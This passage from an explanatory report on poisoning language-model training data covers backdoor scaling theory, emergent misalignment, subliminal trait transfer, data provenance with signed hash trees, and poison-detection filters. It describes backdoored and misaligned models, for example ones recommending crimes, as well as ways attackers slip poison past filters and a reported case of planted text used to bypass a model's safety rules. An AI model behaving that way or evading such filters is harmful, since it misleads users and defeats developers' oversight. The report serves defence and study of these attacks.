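If 1% of the examples are poisoned ones with the value 10, the estimate moves by 0.1 and the squared error rises by 0.01. At 2%, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the squared error rises by 0.04. The total number of examples does not appear in the formula, so ten poisoned examples in 1,000 have the same effect as ten million in a billion.

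The damage grows with the square because the error curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift away from the best estimate costs very little. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the same rule for a model with any number of weights:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g + O(\varepsilon^3).$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the slopes of the poison's loss and the clean loss at the best clean weights, $H$ is the curvature of the clean training loss, and $G$ is the curvature of the error on clean test data. In the one-number example, $H = G = 2$ and $g = -20$, which again gives 0.01. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and that the clean model is exactly at the bottom of its error curve, which rises in every direction from there.

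Real training does not follow the rule. Halder and colleagues pretrained models from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with varying amounts of poison and measured how much the perplexity on clean text rose relative to a matching clean model. The rise fitted a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

but the exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

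One reason could be that developers stop training before a model reaches the bottom of its error curve. The curve still slopes at the stopping point, so a small shift raises the error in direct proportion to $\varepsilon$. Halder and colleagues accept that this adds a linear term, but argue that it cannot explain the fractional exponents of the larger models. They suggest that those exponents come from rare, extreme examples that carry real information.

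Suppose the chance that a clean value exceeds $u$ falls off as $u^{-q}$, so that very large values are rare but not negligible. To limit the influence of poison, the trainer cuts every value off at some level $\tau$. This loses part of the real signal and shifts the estimate by about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. Poison can still shift it by about $\varepsilon\tau$. A higher cutoff reduces the loss of signal and increases the effect of the poison, and the best compromise makes the two about equal:

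$$\tau^{-(q-1)} = \varepsilon\tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \varepsilon^{-1/q}.$$

The remaining shift is about $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$, and squaring it gives damage of about $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 3$, the damage exponent is 4/3. As extreme values become rarer, $q$ grows and this exponent approaches 2, as in the simple rule.

Nobody sets such a cutoff for a language model, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as one. A longer run learns faint patterns that a short run misses, along with more of the poison. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found the spread of curvatures that this explanation requires. But they describe the link to language models as a hypothesis, and it is much less certain than the mathematics of the simplified model.

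The exponent matters to a defender who can remove only some of the poison. Removing nine-tenths of it cuts the damage a hundredfold if the exponent is 2, and about 22-fold if it is 4/3. Halder and colleagues also solve a case in which each pattern has only a few clean examples. The exponent is then $q/(q+2)$, or 0.6 for $q = 3$, so removing nine-tenths of the poison cuts the damage only fourfold.

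### Why clean data might dilute one harm and not the other

A possible explanation is that clean data contains many examples that counteract general damage and none that counteract a backdoor. This is a hypothesis, but a small change to the one-number model shows how it would work. Let the model keep a separate average for each kind of input. For a kind with $n$ clean examples averaging 0 and $m$ poisoned ones with the value $v$, the estimate is

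$$\theta = \frac{m v}{n + m}.$$

For ordinary inputs, $n$ grows with the dataset and the poison's effect shrinks. For inputs containing a trigger that never occurs in clean text, $n$ is zero and the estimate stays at $v$, however much other data the developer adds. Similarly, in the work of Halder and colleagues, a single poisoned example does lasting damage to a pattern that has too few clean examples.

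The evidence supports this only in part. If inputs with the trigger were truly separate, one poisoned document would be enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. Clean training would also leave a backdoor intact, but Souly and colleagues found that it weakened the backdoor. A language model uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training on text without the trigger still affects how the model responds to the trigger.

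The results of Hu and colleagues are harder to reconcile. The company's name surely occurs in ordinary web text, yet it worked far better as a trigger than characters that hardly ever occur there. Perhaps clean text lacks the combination of the name, a file path and a request for a command. A direct test would be to add clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger, and check whether the attacker then needs proportionally more poison.

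### Narrow data with broad effects

The planted behaviour in all these experiments resembled something in the poisoned data. Models can also learn behaviour that appears in none of their training examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Models trained this way begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Training on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course,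 so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers led to harmful answers on 44 unrelated test questions, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong car-maintenance advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which are harder for reviewers to find, caused slightly more misbehaviour than obvious ones.

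Other attempts to produce the effect have had very mixed results. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each kind, they compared the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ afterwards:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Training on insecure code, the original method, produced no misaligned answers (0.00 averaged across the models) on the eight questions researchers usually ask. Discrimination still rose by 0.18 on the broader test, so finding no misaligned answers to the usual questions does not rule out a change.

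Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so its reduced competence may explain part of its score. The researchers used *LoRA*, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Because of Qwen's unusual design, LoRA left an important part of most of its layers unchanged, which may explain Qwen's result better than any natural resistance. The researchers ran each combination only once.

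The share of bad data appears to matter. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the fraction of wrong answers in the training set, and that training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code was enough to suppress it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the training data also included ordinary conversations, five of six models fine-tuned on similar bad advice showed almost no effect, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for how developers train models.

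A few bad records among the hospital's 50,000 would therefore probably not cause emergent misalignment. A contractor who supplied the entire fine-tuning set could cause it, even by accident. Adding harmless data afterwards is a sensible but imperfect precaution. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which repaired models passed the standard evaluations but still misbehaved in contexts that resembled the bad training data.

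Researchers disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. A leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, in pretraining, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Wang and colleagues found a pattern they call a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Adding this pattern to the normal model caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a related set of patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about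 villains and domination.

Another explanation is based on the intention implied by the data, as in the security-course experiment. Others are based on the training process. According to work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), "be bad in general" is a more stable solution than "write bad code only" and fits the training data with lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find a narrower solution that fitted the data equally well, but did not find a clearly better one.

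The persona account has the best direct evidence, because researchers changed the patterns and saw the behaviour change. It does not explain why training strengthens a general persona when a narrow habit would be enough, but the stability argument could, so the explanations may be compatible. Domingues and colleagues note that each rests on different data and models, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

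### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model can acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. A "teacher" model with the trait, such as a preference for cats, generates the unrelated data, and the student is trained on it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed this procedure:

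1. They gave the teacher a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that users normally don't see, telling it to love a certain animal.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on those answers, without the instruction about the animal.
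5. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions 100 times each.

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

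The effect is fragile. When the researchers trained the student with the default prompt but removed it for the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect first strengthened and then weakened as they increased the number of weights that LoRA could train, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It never appeared for dolphins, and Llama 3.1 picked up no traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

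An early explanation was that a model's preferences for certain numbers and certain animals are entangled, so making a number more likely also makes an animal more likely. Later work found that the effect persists without the entangled numbers, and traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that hiding these tokens during training removes most of the effect. This identifies where the signal is, but does not explain how training on numbers makes a model prefer wolves.

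Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a mechanism. They write $h$ for the model's activations on a request $x$, and compare them under the trait prompt and a neutral one:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

This average difference is a *steering vector*. Adding it to the activations of an unprompted model reproduces much of the prompt's effect and slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student that learns to match those numbers develops a similar vector. Blank and colleagues found that removing the vector from the teacher while it was writing eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and that cancelling the corresponding change in the student removed over half of the acquired behaviour.

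The mechanism also explains many of the failures. Traits such as a love of giraffes or frogs did not transfer, and steering with their vectors did not change the model's preferences either. Transfer between different models fails because they represent the same concept differently. Transfer also failed with the simplest method of adjusting weights, because a few very large adjustments obscured the weak but consistent signal. Methods that scale the adjustment for each weight preserved it.

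Blank et al. and Nief et al. both found the effect only with LoRA-style training, so the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Cloud et al. also found it in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

These experiments provide little evidence about an attacker who can plant only a few records, because the teacher generated the student's entire fine-tuning set and no other data was mixed in. In Phantom Transfer, an attack that also hides its message in innocent-looking text, success depends more on the percentage of records that are poisoned than on the number.

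The risk is more realistic for developers who fine-tune on text that another model wrote. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that backdoors, as well as preferences, can pass from teacher to student in this way. Reading the data would not reveal either, since the filtered answers contain only numbers. A developer can check which model wrote the data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares an origin with the model in training, but only if someone recorded those facts when the data was made.

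## Recording where data came from and detecting changes

Records of a training file's origin and changes need to begin on the day the file arrives. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that organisations often think of this too late, and that adding provenance to existing training workflows is difficult. For the hospital with 50,000 patient records, a workable procedure has seven steps:

1. List every dataset and name its owner. Google's internal catalogue gives each version of a dataset a unique identifier and records its dates, format, location, owner and hash. The hospital's list would include the patient records, the contractor's corrected drafts, the doctors' ratings and the test set.
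2. Assess each source. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests asking what rights the developer has to the data and whether the supplier signs its files. NSA advises checking data before storing it and leaving out anything suspicious.
3. Take a fixed copy. Training reads this copy and never the live patient database, which changes all day.
4. Hash and sign the copy on arrival, before anyone cleans it. Nobody would notice an alteration made between arrival and signing.
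5. Save the result of each transformation, such as removing names or duplicates, as a new signed version. Its record gives the old version's hash, the program and settings used, and the person responsible. NSA applies this even to cropping an image.
6. Restrict write access and divide it, so that nobody can alter both the data and its record.
7. Check the hashes and signatures again when training starts. If the check fails, NSA's advice is to abort the run and audit the whole database.

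Step 5 is the hardest to do completely. Programmers can add logging to the software libraries that read and write datasets, but this misses any job that bypasses those libraries. The storage system's logs cover every file access, but Chaudhuri and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from them which model or dataset an access belonged to. Ideally, they would run each job in a *sandbox*, which blocks any file not on a declared list and records everything the job reads and writes. This works only if management makes every team use it.

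### Dividing write access

Google's rule that no single person can change production code began as a defence against insiders, and against outsiders who take over an employee's computer. The hospital could apply the same rule to its data like this:

| Who or what | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Import program | Add new files | Change or delete existing files |
| Data engineer | Read any version, write and sign a new one | Overwrite a version, approve their own work |
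| Reviewer | Approve and countersign a new version | Edit data |
| Storage administrator | Maintain the disks | Edit the log or use the signing keys |
| Training job | Read the approved version | Write to any dataset |

The last row is easy to overlook, but Google warns that training code with too much access could silently poison data during a run or write to the storage that feeds later models. At a small hospital, two engineers can fill the reviewer's role by approving each other's work. Someone has to run the disks, so the storage administrator can still damage files, but the checks in step 7 would reveal the damage.

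### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one bit of the input, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

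Older functions are weaker. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could submit one file for inspection and deliver another. A sample in C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* still labels one file's hash as SHA-1, which developers should not copy. (C2PA is an industry coalition best known for signed labels on photographs and video.)

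A hash gives no protection against someone who can replace the hash as well as the file. Signing prevents this:

1. The hospital creates two linked keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who needs to check its data.
2. It writes a *manifest*, which lists each file with its hash, along with the source, date and version number.
3. Its software hashes the manifest and uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash.
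4. The checker hashes the manifest again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly this manifest.
5. The checker hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest.

A *certificate*, issued by an organisation that both sides trust, links the public key to the hospital's name.

All of this fails if someone steals the private key. An attacker could also substitute an older version of the data, whose signature is still valid, so the training job has to check that the version number is the one the team approved. The signing date is not reliable either, because it comes from the signer's own clock, which an attacker may have set. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 Microsoft paper by Stokes, England and Kane, points out this problem and uses a shared log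 to establish the order of events.

### Logs and hash trees

In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. Each entry has a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. Editing entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. NSA wants a log that no single party can manipulate undetected, and a log on one administrator's server does not meet that standard.

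A *hash tree* arranges the hashes of many files so that one hash at the top, the *root*, covers them all. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses two-digit hashes for four files, A to D. The combined hash of any two hashes is the last two digits of three times the left one plus seven times the right one. This rule would be useless for security, but it shows how a hash tree is structured.

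| | Original | After one byte of C changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 47 | 47 |
| C | 83 | 26 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
| A and B combined | 65 | 65 |
| C and D combined | 59 | 88 |
| Root | 08 | 11 |

The hospital signs only the root. A checker who computes a root of 11 instead of 08 knows that something has changed. The combined hash of A and B still matches, so the change must be in C or D. Comparing the hashes of C and D with their original values shows that C changed.

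The tree also lets an auditor check C without seeing the other files. The auditor needs C itself, D's hash (30) and the combined hash of A and B (65). The auditor hashes C to get 83, combines that with 30 to get 59, and combines 65 with 59 to get 08, which matches the signed root.

Four files took two extra hashes because the tree has two levels above the files. Each further level doubles the number of files the tree can hold and adds one hash to the check. Since

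$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576,$$

an auditor can check one record among 1,048,576 with 20 extra hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with about 34 million bytes for a list of every record's hash. The hospital's 50,000 records would need 16.

Hashes can reveal short records. For example, anyone can hash all eight common blood groups and see which result matches the stored hash. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

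Chaudhuri and colleagues had not decided how detailed records of a dataset's origin should be. Recording only the dataset's address takes little space or effort. A structure that covers every example takes more of both, but it lets someone check whether a particular example was in the dataset. With a hash tree, this check finds only exact copies, because adding one space to an example changes its hash.

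### Test sets, labels and grading code

Someone can raise a model's score without changing the model or its training data. Suppose the supplier's model M got 80 questions wrong, and someone with write access to the answer key changes the key for 30 of them to match M's answers. The score rises from 92% to 95%. A small change to the grading program, such as counting blank answers as correct, could also raise the score.

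The supplier should therefore sign the questions, the answer key and the grading program together, as one version. Stokes and colleagues hash labels along with the data, and their design also covers test sets and software. C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions of a dataset, because an attacker can do harm by changing how the data is divided or the order in which it is fed to the model. Keeping each worker's original labels in a signed file also makes sense, so that later corrections do not hide who gave which answer.

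### A valid signature on poisoned data

Suppose the contractor delivers 2,000 corrected drafts on Monday, and 40 of them give double the proper dose of one drug. The hospital hashes and signs the delivery the same day. On Wednesday a data engineer alters another draft. The check on Friday fails, and the team restores Monday's copy. The restored copy passes every check, and the model trains on the 40 dangerous drafts.

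The valid signature shows that the drafts have not changed since Monday. It does not show that they were harmless on Monday.

C2PA accepts this limit in its technical specification. The aim is only to establish whether provenance data is "correctly formed, and free from tampering", without judging whether it is good or bad. Its guidance on machine learning is less careful and suggests that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions". The title of the paper by Stokes and colleagues also overstates the protection. Their design can prevent changes to data after its creator signs it, but a comment planted on a web page before the crawl would still get a valid signature.

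If the hospital finds poisoned data, signing still lets it rule out any change after Monday, find everything else the contractor delivered, and identify the models trained on it. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed a system that could identify such models, including those not yet in use.

### The ten practices in the 2025 guidance

The May 2025 guidance from NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommends ten practices. These practices protect different things, which matters when defending against poisoning, but the guidance does not sort them that way.

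| Practice | Integrity | Secrecy | Poison already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Yes | No | Lowers the risk and helps trace it |
| 2. Check hashes in storage and transfer | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Sign the original and every revision | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Yes | Yes | No |
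| 6. Encrypt data | Partly | Yes | No |
| 7. Use certified secure storage | Partly | Yes | No |
| 8. Use privacy techniques, such as masking real names | No | Yes | Not their purpose |
| 9. Erase drives securely before reuse | No | Yes | No |
| 10. Reassess risks regularly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Only if assessors look for it |

An organisation could follow practices 2 to 9 fully and still train on poisoned data. NSA and its partners treat poisoning separately and recommend screening the data before every training run. They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but experiments by Souly and colleagues showed a few months later that this is a poor defence against backdoors.

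Under Practice 3, each person who revises the data should sign the revision. With a shared team key, the hospital could still detect outside tampering, but it could not tell which engineer made a change. Under Practice 5, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so the hospital should protect the model's draft summaries the way it protects patient records.

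### Signatures and quantum computers

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Someone with such a computer could work out a hospital's private key from its public key, then sign an altered dataset in the hospital's name. NSA therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures for all data that affects a model's weights, including human ratings.

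A thief can copy encrypted records now and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, but a forger can't fake signatures until then. Even so, a hospital may need to prove in 2040 which data it used to train a model in 2026, and by then a forger might be able to produce an old-style signature with a false date. Long-lived datasets should get quantum-resistant signatures early, or at least have them added alongside the existing signatures before the old method fails.

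NIST has had two standards for such signatures since 2024. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems, including variants of the one behind ML-DSA. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes ML-DSA uses, the attack would take more computing than attacks already known, but acknowledged that improvements could change this assessment.

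In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for moving to its post-quantum standards. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in the new standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them, starting with high-risk systems. NIST now intends to retire the old methods faster, but it gave no new dates in that statement.

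The newer signatures are much larger. An article on post-quantum signatures, Cloudflare's *より良いポスト量子署名アルゴリズムが待っている理由*, gives these sizes:

| Method | Signature size | Signing time (ML-DSA-44 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 64 bytes | 0.15 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 14,000 |

Signing 1,048,576 records separately with SLH-DSA-128s would add about 8.2 gigabytes and take a very long time. With a hash tree, the hospital signs only the root, so the signature's size and slowness hardly matter. This makes SLH-DSA a sensible choice for datasets, though it would be a poor one for a busy website. The hospital should also record which method it used for each signature. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes NSA's wider advice to build systems whose owners can replace such methods quickly.

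### Formats and tools

A team can build all this with its own scripts, but outsiders can check the result more easily if the team uses a common format. These formats overlap a good deal, and most were first designed for something other than training data.

C2PA's credentials are signed manifests. The manifest for a single-file dataset needs one hash, while the manifest for a larger dataset can list addresses and hashes. Most dataset formats can't hold a manifest, so it goes in a separate file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the specification as an international standard, but is about labelling AI-generated media. C2PA has published a small example dataset, but this is little evidence that developers use the format for training data.

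An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into a system. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX, which added fields for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the hashes in them, and recommends adding a signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a way to verify that a model is authentic and unaltered. The format's manifest lists the path and hash of every file and, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, can also hold information about the training data. OpenSSF initially described model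 signatures as a first step, with dataset signatures to follow. By July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* described the format as covering datasets and agent workflows too.

Google's approach uses SLSA, a set of security levels for software. At the higher levels, the system that builds the software must produce a signed record of how it did so, and the person who started the build must not control that system. These requirements are difficult to meet for AI training, which takes a long time and needs special hardware. In 2024 Google was still adopting SLSA for its models. Chaudhuri and colleagues preferred SLSA records to an AI bill of materials because they thought a SLSA record and a model card would together contain the same information. They said this view might change.

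The design by Stokes and colleagues tracks changes to a dataset most directly. Each new version has a *transformation manifest* that points to the manifests of its sources, so an investigator can trace a model through its cleaned data to the original files. A public log holds the manifests or their hashes. Stokes and colleagues built it as a web service on Microsoft's cloud, and C2PA cites the work in its guidance.

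There is much better evidence that signing is used for models than for datasets. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face has long offered signing, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that developers rarely used it, probably because managing the keys is a nuisance. They recommend Sigstore, a free service that issues temporary keys and records signatures in a public log, so developers don't have to manage long-term keys.

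The hospital would probably do best to sign its datasets in the OpenSSF format and keep a bill of materials that records, for each model, the hash of the dataset version the model was trained on. Starting with a signed manifest matters more than choosing the perfect format.

### Costs, changing web pages and deletion

Hashing costs little, because a single processor working at one gigabyte a second can hash ten terabytes in under three hours. The team can also split the data into chunks and share the work among several processors. Storage costs more. A ten-terabyte dataset that goes through six transformations takes up about 70 terabytes if the team keeps every version and all are the same size. The team could instead keep only the original, the final version and the exact programs and settings used in between, provided that the programs give the same output every time. For the hospital,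 whose text records are small, staff time for approvals and investigations would probably cost the most.

Changes to web data are hard to detect because a page has no fixed original. A developer can use a published hash to detect content that changed after a dataset's maintainer listed it, but a new crawl has no earlier hash to compare with. In that case, the developer can only save the crawler's results in dated batches and sign each batch when it is complete. The same method could work for data that grows continuously, such as the doctors' ratings.

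For crawled data, NSA suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it would also discard most original writing, which appears in only one place. NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

The need to delete data conflicts with keeping a permanent log. A patient may ask the hospital to erase a record, or the hospital's right to keep it may expire. The NSA acknowledges that an organisation may need to delete old material and recommends append-only databases "where feasible".

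The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by logging only hashes of patient records and keeping the records themselves in ordinary storage, where staff can delete them. If each record's hash is computed with a secret random number, staff delete that number too, so nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the patient. They log the deletion and sign a new version of the dataset.

With a hash tree, the hospital can delete a patient's record and keep only its 32-byte hash, and an auditor can still verify every other record against the old root. If the hospital had signed a single hash of the whole file, the deletion would make the old signature impossible to check. Even the retained hash may count as personal data under some privacy laws, so the hospital should get legal advice before it builds the log. It also has to delete the record from backups and every earlier version of the dataset,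 which it can find through the provenance record.

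## Finding poisoned data and removing its effects

Since signatures cannot reveal poison that was in a file before it was signed, the team has to look for it in the data or in the trained model. In a large corpus, the poison can be so rare that it is hard to find with random checks or automatic filters.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Reviewers read 100,000 documents chosen at random, or one in every thousand. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the reviewers miss all of them is

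$$0.999^{250} \approx 0.78.$$

Reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned, and they would still have to recognise it.

An automatic filter can check every document, but it will also flag some clean ones. In a corpus of about 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones flags about a million. If about 250 documents are poisoned and the filter catches them all, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A team can't read a million documents, so it either discards them all or makes the filter less sensitive and misses more poison.

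Discarding clean data does some harm. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for datasets that combine several kinds of media, warns that a filter may remove more data from some sources than others, changing the mix of what remains. At the hospital, a filter might discard notes about rare diseases because few other notes resemble them. *TraceGuard* also cautions against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm.

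Even very accurate filters let some poisoned data through. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to submit 250,000, which they estimate is 0.00029% of the data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker would have to submit only 25,000.

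Multiplying the attacker's work by a thousand is still worth doing. But the calculation assumes that each document passes or fails the filter independently, and an attacker who finds one wording that passes can reuse it. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can test their text on publicly released filters before posting it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to keep their filters secret, and to plant known poison in the data to check that nobody has weakened the filter.

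In a reported case from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. If that account is right, one person working alone got poisoned data past a major developer's filters.

### Filters that read the text

*Deduplication* removes repeated documents, so it works only against attackers who plant the same document more than once. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their filters, it did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different page, which made each document unique. Rules about length, repetition and symbols have a similar weakness, because they catch only poison that looks like junk.

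A *word-frequency test* compares suspect data with data the team trusts. For each word $w$, it divides the word's share of the suspect text by its share of the trusted text:

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{trusted}}(w)}.$$

If a drug's name is one word in 1,000 in the contractor's drafts and one in 50,000 in the hospital's own, the ratio of the two frequencies is 50. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed every example containing a word whose ratio exceeded a threshold, which they set so that the test would flag at most 5% of ordinary examples. The test found all the poison in a dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick", but none in a dataset about Israeli dishes, where the poison used ordinary words. In a web corpus, the test would also flag huge numbers of harmless misspellings and user names.

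A *language-model judge* is a model that reads each example and flags any that look suspicious. It can recognise harmful meaning in ordinary words, but only if the example contains some sign of harm. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested a judge and three anomaly detectors. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because these resembled ordinary mathematics questions and answers.

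Sometimes no single example is suspicious, and the poison is a pattern across many of them. In one attack that Draganov and colleagues reconstructed, a model learns to answer a request for a random flower with one of four names, each of which is code for an answer to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers gave a judge the code, it removed all 1,035 such examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones, but a real defender would rarely have the code.

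A developer can also have another model rewrite every example, without trying to identify the poison. Tests by Graf and colleagues showed that this *paraphrasing* removes strange strings much better than it removes false claims.

### Filters that use the model's activations

A model that learns a backdoor has to represent the trigger somewhere in its activations, so poisoned examples may stand out there even if they look normal to a person. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several ways to look for such outliers. *Activation clustering* sorts the examples with one label into groups with similar activations, and a small separate group is suspicious. It can wrongly flag an unusual but genuine group, such as penguins among pictures of birds. An *isolation forest* repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits.

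Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that gives each example a score:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the activations of each example as a vector $r_i$, and subtract the average vector $\bar{r}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector of the matrix that has those vectors as its rows.
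4. Compute each example's score, $s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
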